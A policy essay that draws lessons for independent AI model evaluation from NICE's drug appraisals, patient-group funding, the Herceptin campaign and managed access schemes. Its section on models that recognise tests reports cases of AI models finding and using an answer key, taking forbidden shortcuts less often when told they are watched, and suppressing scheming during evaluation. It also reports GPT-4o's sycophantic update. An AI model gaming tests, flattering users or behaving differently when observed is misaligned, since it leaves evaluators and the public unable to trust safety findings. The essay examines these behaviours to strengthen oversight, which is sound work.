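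Challenges are harder to handle when an outsider wants to stop the release of a model that has passed. Automatically delaying release after every challenge would give competitors an easy way to hold each other back, but if challenges never delayed release, an appeal might come too late to prevent harm. The panel could conduct a preliminary review within two or three days and suspend the release only if the challenge was credible and the possible damage severe.

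For example, suppose a three-week delay would cost the developer and its customers $200 million, and a disaster would cost $100 billion. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can estimate such a reduction precisely, but the panel could ask whether the evidence made one that large plausible.

The panel should be more willing to suspend a release that the developer can't reverse. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but once it publishes a model's weights, other people can keep copies whatever the panel decides. Delaying public release doesn't reduce the risks from a company's internal use of a model, so the panel would need the power to restrict that use when an appeal concerned those risks.

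## Pressure from patient groups, users and campaigners

Patients and users can put pressure on an evaluator without lodging an appeal. Like the company, they often want the product to be available, but they also know things about it that the evaluator needs to find out.

### What patients know that trials miss

For *It's not evidence, it's insight*, Staley and Doherty (2016) interviewed nine members of a NICE committee about the written statements they receive from patient groups. One member remembered a patient who had stopped taking a drug for a couple of days because the diarrhoea it caused would have kept them from the meeting. The company's evidence had listed gut problems as one side effect among many. In another appraisal, the trials had measured how much of the skin psoriasis covered, but patients cared more about whether it was visible or on their joints.

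Patients can also explain why a drug might work differently outside a trial. Insulin glargine controlled blood sugar no better than standard insulin in the trials and cost far more. But patients told the committee that they went to bed afraid of their blood sugar falling dangerously low, so some avoided taking standard insulin. The committee asked for a survey to find out how common this was and how it would affect survival. With the extra evidence, it accepted that some patients would do better on glargine.

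The committee members found the statements most useful for interpreting other evidence, but all except one worried that patients' accounts weren't robust enough. One described striking insights as "occasional". Such interviews are a poor guide to how often patients change a decision, because people remember the best examples.

Gentilini and Rana (2024), in *How are patient inputs considered in HTA?*, compared patients' written submissions with NICE's final documents in 15 appraisals of drugs for ultra-rare diseases. On average, NICE explicitly acknowledged about half of the themes patients raised in these documents. Companies had already raised 82% of the patients' themes. The new ones were mainly about access to care, a treatment's effect on mental health, and costs to families, but NICE did not credit patients with a point about either of the last two in any final document. The committees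 may have discussed these points without recording them, but they seem to have used patients' input more to understand the disease than to learn anything new about the drug.

Patients may have more influence if an agency asks them earlier. The European Medicines Agency consults patients when it advises companies on developing a drug, while the companies can still change what their trials measure. According to *Patient Engagement and Patient Experience Data in Regulatory Review*, patients' input prompted further thought in 52% of cases over four years and changed the final advice in 20%.

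### Who funds the patient groups

Drug companies fund many of the groups that speak for patients. *Financial interests of patient organisations contributing to technology assessment* (Mandeville, Barker and colleagues, 2019) covers 53 organisations that contributed to 41 NICE appraisals published in 2015 and 2016. Thirty-eight of the organisations (72%) had taken money from the maker of the drug being appraised or a competitor in the year they contributed or the year before.

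NICE's committees knew about only 30 of the 144 financial interests that the researchers found. NICE did not require groups to declare 71 of the other 114, because it asked for a declaration only when a group nominated someone to give evidence. The groups should have declared the remaining 43.

Most of the groups could probably have survived without money from drug companies. The median group got about 3% of its income from them, although one got nearly 70% from three manufacturers. The researchers also tested whether undisclosed interests were associated with NICE's decisions, but had too few appraisals to get a clear answer.

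NICE planned to review its disclosure policy in 2019, after the researchers sent it their recommendations. On its form for patient organisations, it now asks about money received in the previous 12 months from the treatment's maker or its competitors. But in five of the 15 appraisals that Gentilini and Rana studied, the form had a question about links to the tobacco industry instead. All the groups said they had none, so the committee learned nothing from their answers about links to drug companies.

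Gentilini and Rana report financial ties in eight of the 15 appraisals, although the payments they list cover nine. Of the other six, one had no submission from a patient organisation, and in five NICE asked the tobacco question. Ties were therefore present in at least eight of the nine appraisals in which NICE asked a group the right question. The payments ranged from £5,000 to about £74,000.

#### Does the money change what groups say?

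The best evidence on industry funding of patient groups is from Canada, where groups must declare their conflicts of interest when they comment on whether public drug plans should pay for a medicine. *Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views* (Lexchin 2019) covers 372 submissions from 93 groups. In 75% of the submissions, the group had a financial tie to the drug's maker. Lexchin and a retired doctor rated the groups' views without knowing who had funded each group.

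Of the 268 submissions in the main comparison, 90% were positive about the drug. The figure was 88% for groups with ties to its maker and 96% for groups with no ties to any drug company, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lexchin suggests that groups may write only when they strongly believe a drug will help, and warns that his study can't establish whether funding influences their views. Only 23 of the submissions came from groups with no ties, and until 2017 the cancer drug programme excluded groups that depended on a single company.

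When the cancer programme provisionally refused a drug, 17 of the 19 funded groups that commented disagreed. Their funding may have influenced them, but too few unfunded groups commented to compare the two. Lexchin also cites 147 American groups that opposed a plan to discourage doctors from choosing the most expensive drugs. Drug companies funded 110 of them, or 75%. But other surveys he cites found that between two-thirds and 83% of American patient groups take industry money, so a random selection of groups might have included a similar share with funding.

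Mandeville and colleagues describe a study of American guidelines on opioid painkillers that found a clearer link between funding and the positions groups took. Groups funded by opioid manufacturers were significantly more likely to oppose the guidelines than groups with no industry funding. Patients and manufacturers both usually want a new drug approved, so funding may make little difference to what groups say about it. It may matter more when their interests conflict, as they did over opioids.

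Money can also affect which patients an agency hears from. Gentilini and Parvanova (2023), in *Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK*, found that 74 drug companies gave £22.6 million to 341 organisations in 2020. About 90% of the money went to groups concerned with diseases for which the donor had a drug on sale or in development. A group with a corporate donor can pay someone to write a good submission, while patients whose disease no company is interested in may have nobody to write one. NICE could therefore hear from an unrepresentative selection of patients even if every group was honest.

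### The campaign for Herceptin

In May 2005 researchers announced that Herceptin, made by Roche, roughly halved the risk of an aggressive form of early breast cancer coming back. In the main trial, about 86% of women given Herceptin were free of the disease after two years, compared with 77% of those who did not get it. The result was impressive, although most women would have been free of the disease after two years without the drug.

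NICE had recommended Herceptin for advanced cancer in 2002, but it couldn't yet appraise the drug for early cancer because European regulators hadn't licensed that use. Local NHS bodies called primary care trusts had to decide whether to pay for it, and they reached different decisions.

*Depoliticisation, Resilience and the Herceptin Post-Code Lottery Crisis* (Wood, 2015) describes the campaign that followed. Barbara Clark, a patient in Somerset, threatened to go to the European Court of Human Rights, and her trust agreed to pay for the drug. A group of Staffordshire patients called Women Fighting for Herceptin delivered a petition with 34,000 signatures to Downing Street and met a health minister. Established cancer charities joined in, and *The Sun* launched its own appeal. National newspapers published 87 articles about Herceptin in October alone.

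One medically trained patient later told Testing Treatments, a website about medical evidence, that the campaign had led her to feel she had very little chance of surviving without Herceptin. She had joined it because the figures on a charity's website and in the press made it seem absurd to withhold the drug.

#### Who paid

Women Fighting for Herceptin had free help from the public relations firm Porter Novelli, which also worked for Roche's global team in Switzerland. A former Roche employee at the firm had put them in touch. A public health doctor complained to the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which enforces the British drug industry's own rules on promotion.

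In *Consultant in Public Health Medicine v Roche*, the PMCPA's panel found that Roche had paid the group nothing. The group's leader had given a talk to Roche staff and received only her expenses and some flowers. On appeal, the PMCPA found one breach of the rules, because a Roche press release had directed British journalists to a website promoting the drug to Americans.

This is the fullest public account of the money, but the panel depended heavily on what Roche told it. In PMCPA's *Media/Director v Roche*, a related case about the company's publicity, Roche said that journalists at one of its meetings had signed confidentiality agreements when they had not, and the PMCPA publicly reprimanded the company for giving inaccurate evidence. The same case includes a correction to *The Guardian*'s report that a charity got 31% of its funding from drug companies. The charity said the true figure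 was 7%.

#### What ministers and NICE did

In October 2005 the health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, said she wanted Herceptin available within weeks of its licence. She later told trusts not to refuse it solely because of its cost, and Tony Blair, the prime minister, suggested that they provide it. Public Finance's *Prescription for a muddle* accused Hewitt of blaming NICE for a delay when the drug didn't yet have a licence for early cancer. In April 2006 the Court of Appeal ruled against a trust that had refused to treat another patient, Ann Marie Rogers.

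NICE recommended Herceptin for early breast cancer that August, and advised doctors to check patients' hearts first. Wood found no sign that ministers had interfered with the appraisal itself. NICE and the health department exchanged only eight emails mentioning Herceptin in October and November 2005, at the height of the campaign, and these were about handling the press. NICE's staff also kept the pressure away from the committee. But emails don't record phone calls, and the officials Wood interviewed had an interest in defending NICE's independence.

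Ministers had little need to interfere in NICE's decision because they had already told trusts to provide the drug. A refusal would have meant taking it away from women who were expecting it.

The campaign probably had a more lasting effect on NICE's procedures. In November 2005 NICE introduced a faster appraisal that could start before a drug had its licence, and Herceptin was the first drug to go through it. An academic group checked the company's evidence instead of producing its own full assessment, as in the later appraisal of Enhertu. NICE might have made this change anyway, because people had complained for years about how long it took. Either way, pressure for faster AI evaluations could similarly leave more of the analysis to the company.

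### Paying for drugs that NICE had refused

The British government later set up the Cancer Drugs Fund, which from April 2011 had £200 million a year to pay for cancer drugs in England that NICE had rejected or not yet appraised. Politicians had promised the fund after angry campaigns over earlier refusals.

NICE could still reject a drug, but the NHS might pay for it anyway. This also weakened NICE's bargaining position, since a company that could sell through the fund had less reason to cut its price. Patients with other diseases had no such fund, even if a treatment for them would have produced more health for the same money.

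In a 2017 evaluation of the fund in *Annals of Oncology*, Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues examined the 47 uses of drugs that it covered in January 2015. Only 18 (38%) had trial evidence of a statistically significant improvement in survival, and the median gain among those was 3.1 months. The others may still have helped some patients, for example by delaying tumour growth. But the National Audit Office had found in 2015 that the health department and NHS England lacked the data to tell what difference the fund had made to patients.

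By March 2016 the Cancer Drugs Fund had cost about £1.3 billion and repeatedly exceeded its budget. The government reformed it that year and let NICE decide which drugs could enter. The fund now pays temporarily for promising drugs while researchers collect better evidence, or while the NHS arranges routine funding, as with Enhertu. Temporary funding is a much better way to respond to patients who can't wait. An AI evaluator could similarly allow a limited release to collect evidence, but its findings would matter much less if a minister could exempt any popular model from them.

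### Who would put pressure on an AI evaluator

#### Users

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users loved GPT-4o's warm manner, and some said that losing it felt like losing a friend. After they protested, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given how many people use ChatGPT, that could still have been hundreds of thousands of users.

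OpenAI made these decisions itself, but an evaluator that wanted to restrict a model like GPT-4o would face the same resistance. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that the model encouraged a relative's delusions or suicide. Some users said it had comforted them through illness or loneliness. The model could have harmed some people and helped others, so an evaluator would need to hear from both groups.

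However, users' preferences are a poor guide to safety. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people excessively. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed to the problem. It withdrew the update within days, after other users publicly complained and posted examples. Like the patients who described their fear of low blood sugar, these users noticed something important that the tests had missed.

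#### Businesses

Many businesses build products on AI models, and they have reason to oppose the withdrawal of a model they depend on. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business.

Some business users have already lobbied against AI rules. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to delay parts of the AI Act for two years. In November, the European Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission had other reasons to do this, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. An evaluator should take businesses' evidence about disruption seriously, but the cost of switching models is not evidence that a model is safe.

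#### Campaign groups

Campaigners on both sides of the debate over AI regulation have taken money from people or companies with an interest in the outcome. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

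Other groups, like some evaluators, rely on donors with strong views about AI's dangers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, got most of its money from a 2021 gift by the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. An evaluator that asked groups only about money from developers would miss the influence of such donors.

#### People who never chose the system

Some of the people an AI system affects are not its customers. In Michigan, an automated system wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud between 2013 and 2015. They hadn't chosen the system and couldn't switch to another. The state agency using it relied on an outside developer for data, and Kalkar and colleagues cite research which found that the agency failed to give state auditors complete and timely information.

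Kalkar and colleagues argue that current AI laws confuse whom to evaluate with whose decisions the evaluation should help. A developer may want to know if its model could help someone make a weapon, whereas a school needs to know if an AI tutor built on that model works for its pupils. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to study accessibility, effects on jobs and public services, and who benefits from a system and who bears its burdens. They also think the focus on catastrophe lets developers set too much of the agenda.

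A test of a model alone can't tell a school what it needs to know. But evaluating catastrophic risks also serves people outside the AI companies, because they too would suffer in a catastrophe. Since expert evaluators are scarce, it would make sense to leave tests for weapons risks to specialists and give most of the work of evaluating AI in schools or benefits services to people who know those services.

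The proposal gives affected communities a limited role. Evaluators would have to name the affected groups in their plans and might include local experts in their teams, but the communities would mainly receive a public statement and combined findings after the evaluation. By contrast, NICE lets patient groups comment on the scope of an appraisal before it begins, when they can still influence the questions.

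### Hearing these groups without giving them control

Governments could fund patient groups to make them less dependent on companies. According to Lexchin, the Dutch health ministry spends more than €40 million a year on patient and consumer groups, and almost all Swedish groups get public money. In Canada, many groups turned to drug companies after the federal government cut their funding in the 1990s. Replacing all the company money British groups received in 2020 would cost £22.6 million a year, about a third of what the health department gives NICE.

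A publicly funded group may hesitate to criticise the minister who funds it. Lexchin found no research on whether Dutch and Swedish groups take different positions from groups that rely on companies. For AI, an independent fund with multi-year grants would be safer than annual grants from a ministry that wants to attract AI companies. The fund should favour people with no other sponsor, such as benefit claimants, over businesses that can pay for their own lobbying.

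When a patient group discloses a donation, the amount means little unless the group's income is also known. A gift of £60,000 is 1% of a charity's income if it receives £6 million a year, but 60% if it receives £100,000. The Scottish Medicines Consortium, Scotland's equivalent of NICE for new drugs, publishes the share of each contributing group's income that comes from the drug industry. France makes companies report their payments in a public database, so officials can check what the groups declare. An AI evaluator should ask groups for the same information, and also ask about free computing, free access to models and donations from individual investors.

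Lexchin would go further and exclude groups that get more than half their income from one company. This would prevent the worst conflicts of interest, but it could silence patients with a rare disease that only one company is trying to treat. Hearing from such a group and publicly disclosing its funders seems better, as long as the group has no say in the final decision.

At NICE, patients with the disease can give evidence but don't sit on the committee, because they have a personal stake in the outcome. The committee includes lay members who can vote but have no direct experience of the condition. An AI evaluator could likewise invite users, workers and campaigners to comment on its test plan and give evidence, while people without such a stake reach the verdict. The evaluator should test any important factual claim, as NICE's committee did when it asked for a survey about insulin.

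People who submit evidence will also want to know how it was used. In *Patient advocate perspectives on involvement in HTA*, one advocate described the process as "ticking a box". An evaluator could avoid giving that impression by answering each main point briefly in writing, which would also make it harder to ignore points that only users had raised.

Small groups may need practical support as well. Staff at the Scottish agency read drafts of patient groups' submissions and suggest improvements. The agency received 232 submissions from 2021 to 2023, and groups strengthened 77% of them after this advice (Cairns, Russell and colleagues, 2025, *PD241 Supporting Patient Groups To Enhance Their Input To Health Technology Assessment*). Staff have to be careful not to steer groups towards what the committee wants to hear.

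Even a well-supported consultation will miss people whom no organisation represents. To reach them, an evaluator could survey a random sample of the public or convene a panel chosen by lot. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86% of Americans wanted independent safety standards for AI developers even if AI developed more slowly. This support was not evident from the protests over GPT-4o, though some of the same people might object if the standards meant losing their favourite model.

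An evaluator can also reduce the pressure by planning for people who already depend on a product. When NICE refuses a drug, its guidance normally lets patients already taking it on the NHS continue until they and their doctor decide to stop. An AI evaluator could give existing users and businesses a few months to switch to another model, unless the danger was too urgent. This could protect them from sudden disruption without changing the evaluator's finding.

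## How far the comparison with medicines holds

Health agencies have learned a lot about resisting pressure, but AI evaluators may not be able to apply those lessons. NICE advises the main buyer of a product that stays the same, and it measures the benefit in an agreed unit. An AI evaluator usually has no control over sales and no agreed unit of benefit, and the model it has just tested may change within weeks. The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. The few companies that build such models employ many of the people who know how to test them.

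The five differences are real, but health agencies have faced milder versions of most of them, and their results are a reasonable guide to which parts of the comparison to trust.

### Power over sales

The NHS doesn't routinely provide a drug without a positive recommendation from NICE, as *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* explains. In Canada, the national HTA agency only makes recommendations, and a separate alliance negotiates prices for the public drug plans. In *Health technology assessment and price negotiation alignment for rare disorder drugs*, Rawson (2022) followed non-cancer drugs for rare disorders through both stages. Almost 90% of those with a positive recommendation got a price agreement, while 71% of those with a negative one got no negotiation. Companies therefore have a lot to lose from a bad assessment, although the alliance might have turned away some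 of the same drugs without the agency's advice.

An AI developer doesn't automatically lose customers after a bad evaluation. Stopping its sales would take a law like the EU's AI Act, whereas a health service only has to decline to buy a medicine.

However, NICE's power also comes from regulations, and governments could give an AI evaluator some of the same power through their own purchasing. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, 5% of it from public bodies. A rule that public bodies may buy only independently evaluated models would put $1 billion a year at stake, more than 300 times the maximum Illinois fine for one violation. The rule wouldn't affect models that the developer uses only internally, so for those an evaluator would still depend on a law or a contract.

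### Deciding without a QALY

An evaluator that calls a model "acceptably safe" combines a finding about the model with a judgement about how much danger other people should accept. The QALY and the threshold help NICE separate the two, but no such unit exists for catastrophic risk.

Expected deaths, an obvious candidate measure, would count a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million people the same as the certain loss of 10,000, though many people would not regard them as equally bad. The estimates would also be far less reliable than NICE's. In the appraisals that Walton and colleagues studied, the review groups raised the average cost per QALY by a factor of about 1.6, whereas two competent teams could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

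The QALY hasn't settled NICE's value judgements, though. Charlton and DiStefano (2024), in *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy*, examined 20 of NICE's policy documents and tried to fit their moral commitments together. Many supported each other, but others conflicted, including those on which patients deserve priority, what it is reasonable to decide when evidence is uncertain, and whether innovation is valuable for its own sake. The study covered NICE's written policies and left its committees' decisions for later work.

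The first six evaluations in NICE's programme for very rare diseases didn't formally include a cost per QALY, according to *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*. NICE eventually recommended all six drugs, some with conditions, and introduced a threshold for the programme in 2017. Six cases don't prove much, but they suggest that a committee with no threshold to cite finds it hard to refuse.

Relying on a single number can also lead an agency to overlook uncertainty in the evidence. *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?* reviewed 29 appraisals of cancer drugs from 2014 to 2016 and found that funding depended on the expected cost per QALY, not on how uncertain the evidence was. An AI evaluator that used one overall risk score might similarly pass a model because its estimated risk was low, even if little evidence supported the estimate.

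Germany's health technology assessment agency, IQWiG, offers a better precedent for AI. It grades the size of a drug's added benefit as minor, considerable or major, and separately grades the evidence as a hint, an indication or proof. An AI evaluator could report how much a model helps a novice build a weapon and, on a separate scale, how certain the evaluator is of that finding. Legislators could then set a limit for each kind of danger without first agreeing on a common unit for measuring them all.

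### Products that change within weeks

A dose of Enhertu sold in 2030 should contain the same drug that the DESTINY-Breast04 trial tested, but an AI developer can change a model, its filters or the tools it can use in an afternoon. AISI suggests testing again after a significant change, such as connecting a model to web search. It also suggests retesting after outside developments that could give users new ways to draw out a model's abilities. Such developments can make a finding outdated even if the developer changes nothing.

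Wider use also reveals problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had exposed failures that the company's earlier tests missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access. The response was sensible, but OpenAI alone decided when the model was safe enough to use again.

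#### Managed access

Health agencies already approve some drugs provisionally through managed access agreements, such as those used by the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund. Each agreement lists the data the NHS will collect for a second appraisal and sets the drug's price until then. McPhail and Bubela report that this period is meant to last up to two years for cancer drugs, and that hospitals must submit their treatment data to get the funding.

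NICE doesn't use managed access for every drug with uncertain evidence. *Trends In Uncertainties And Outcomes Following An Assessment Of Cancer Topic Suitability* (Paul, Wakefield and colleagues, 2025) describes how NICE staff and clinicians first assess whether a cancer medicine is suitable for it. An AI evaluator would need a similar check, because a month of monitored use could show how often a model's filters fail but would provide almost no evidence about rare disasters.

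The results in medicine have been mixed. Pijeira Perez and Hughes (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Technologies Conditionally Approved*, identified 54 conditional recommendations by NICE and examined whether companies had returned with the evidence NICE wanted. Lovell and colleagues, citing a fuller version of this work and another study, warn of widespread failure to comply with data requests and of data that didn't address the main uncertainties. In Canada, Ontario has had a policy for such agreements since 2011, but McPhail and Bubela found that it was funding only two drugs this way by the end of 2020.

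Managed access can also be very slow. The first agreement covered elosulfase alfa, a treatment for Morquio A syndrome, a very rare inherited disease. NICE accepted the drug provisionally in December 2015 and recommended it for routine use in April 2022, more than six years later. Stevens, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Elosulfase alfa in the treatment of mucopolysaccharidosis type IVA*, explain that drugs for such small groups of patients often reach NICE with little evidence. Several of them worked for the drug's maker, BioMarin.

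#### Early value assessment

NICE's early value assessments of devices and digital products are a closer match for AI than medicines are, because these products also change quickly. Lovell and colleagues counted 21 of these assessments by May 2025, and in 19 of them NICE recommended collecting more evidence. No product had yet completed the evidence collection period, which was usually three years, long enough for a leading AI developer to release 18 models.

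The companies have weak incentives to collect good data. They must tell NICE their plans within six months and then report every year, and NICE can withdraw its guidance if they don't comply. But there are no agreed quality standards, the NHS doesn't have to fund the products, and a single round of research grants had supported only seven projects. Most of these products are also low-risk, so NICE can safely wait for data, which an AI evaluator often can't do.

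Lovell and colleagues mention Buxton's law, which holds that a rigorous evaluation of a new technology always seems premature until it is too late to do one. Provisional approval is a reasonable answer, but withdrawing a product that people already use is difficult. The NHS may not recover what it spent on training and software, and removing the product can add further costs. In Belgium, *Navigating market access after conditional reimbursement* proposes a plan solely for communicating the withdrawal of funding from drugs for rare diseases.

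AI evaluators could adopt provisional approval but make it expire automatically. Permission to use a model might end after 90 days unless the developer had supplied the agreed data, so nobody would have to make the difficult decision to withdraw it. The evaluator would also need a legal right to the data, because an AI developer holds most of the records of how people use its models, whereas hospitals record how NHS patients fare on a drug.

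### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug, an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. Patients in a drug trial may take their pills more regularly when someone is watching, but the trial can allow for this by watching the comparison group just as closely. This method doesn't correct for a change in the behaviour of the product itself.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified the web research test it was taking, found the answer key and used it. In other work, Anthropic examined its models' internal workings and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a coding test, compared with under 1% of real conversations. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition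 to nearly American levels within months.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most when it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic judged such recognition to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But the company published little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

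A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In one exercise designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the instructions said that the exercise was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. The author calls the result very tentative, and it overturned the author's own finding from four days earlier.

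However, evaluators can't assume that every model is worse than its test results suggest. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared safety tests of OpenAI's agents with similar situations in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its score substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted the score substantially in the other. Some models may therefore fail because they have misunderstood what the tester wants.

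Evaluators also have no single score they could use to correct their results. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues studied 37 open-weight models, 24 of which could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance. Several of these had mostly learned what a benchmark looks like, and they did no better than guessing once the researchers separated a question's format from its purpose. How well a model recognised tests was also a poor predictor of most other measures of how it responded to them.

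#### Which findings survive

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the gap as:

evaluation differential = rate of a behaviour in tests − rate in ordinary use

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, which is below the 10% limit. But if being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%. Running the same test a thousand more times would make the 5% estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal the 25% rate.

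Tests give better evidence of what a model can do than of how it usually behaves. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim that it rarely deceives people is much weaker, because a model might hide deception from testers. Evaluators should therefore trust proof of a dangerous ability more than a record of good behaviour.

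More realistic tests would help, and *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends them, along with keeping information about tests out of models' training. But realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its July incident, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access among the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work. These limits make a model less likely to harm someone outside the test, but they may also make it easier for the model to guess that it is being tested.

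The most useful precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until it was over. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and the EU later added road tests to its approval process. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in real use, but this is becoming harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

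### A handful of suppliers

Health agencies have dealt with powerful single suppliers in very rare diseases, where often only one company makes a treatment. England has a separate process for these drugs, with its own committee and threshold, as *Are supplemental appraisal/reimbursement processes needed for rare disease treatments?* describes. In 2017 NICE introduced a threshold of £100,000 per QALY, which could rise to £300,000 for the largest benefits, so the NHS agreed to pay far more where it had no alternative.

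A refusal may not be final either. *An international comparative analysis of public reimbursement of orphan drugs* found that Canada's public drug plans were still negotiating over Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis drug, after both of the country's assessment bodies had recommended against it. In England, NICE rejected Orkambi in 2016, but the NHS reached a deal with the drug's maker in October 2019, after a long campaign by patients.

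An AI evaluator is better placed than NICE to hold back a new product, because most users can keep their current model or switch to a competitor's, whereas patients refused Orkambi had no similar drug. But AI evaluators often recruit from developers, and the pilots at OpenAI run partly on the company's own systems. NICE doesn't get its economists or computers from the company it is assessing.

Apollo Research accepts that outsiders can't realistically know a training run as well as the developer does, but argues that evaluators can build expertise in detecting scheming by working with several developers, as long as assessments become normal across the industry. The need for industry-wide assessment is a good reason to make participation compulsory. Public money for computing would make evaluators less dependent on developers.

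### Which lessons survive

The lessons about money and tenure depend very little on what is being evaluated. In any field, an evaluator can fear losing a client and a director can hope for a second term. The pollution experiment in Gujarat, for example, found lenient auditors in an industry that has little in common with medicine.

The lessons about publication also apply to AI, since readers of any evaluation need to know its conclusions and what the company withheld. Test questions are the exception, because a developer could train its next model on them if they were published.

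The methods and timetables of health technology assessment transfer badly, because AI evaluators need repeated tests, evidence from real use and findings that expire.

This division could be wrong, and the following observations would count against it.

| Judgement | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Taking the choice of evaluator away from companies will help in AI too | Evaluators chosen by developers report as many planted flaws as assigned ones, year after year |
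| Long single terms and secure budgets will help in AI too | Unprotected evaluators publish findings that embarrass their governments as often as protected ones do |
| Evaluators should publish their conclusions and terms | Developers respond by sharing so much less evidence that evaluators miss more flaws than they did under confidential terms |
| Methods built for medicines won't be enough | Pre-release tests closely predict how models from several developers behave in ordinary use |
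| Timetables built for medicines are too slow | Findings about one version nearly always hold for the versions released over the following year |

Evaluators could start checking the fourth judgement now. Before each release, they could record a forecast of how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use, then compare it with the developer's monitoring records six months later. If the forecasts for 20 models were mostly within a factor of two of the recorded rates, pre-release tests would deserve much more of the trust that NICE places in clinical trials. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots at OpenAI are too short for one such comparison.
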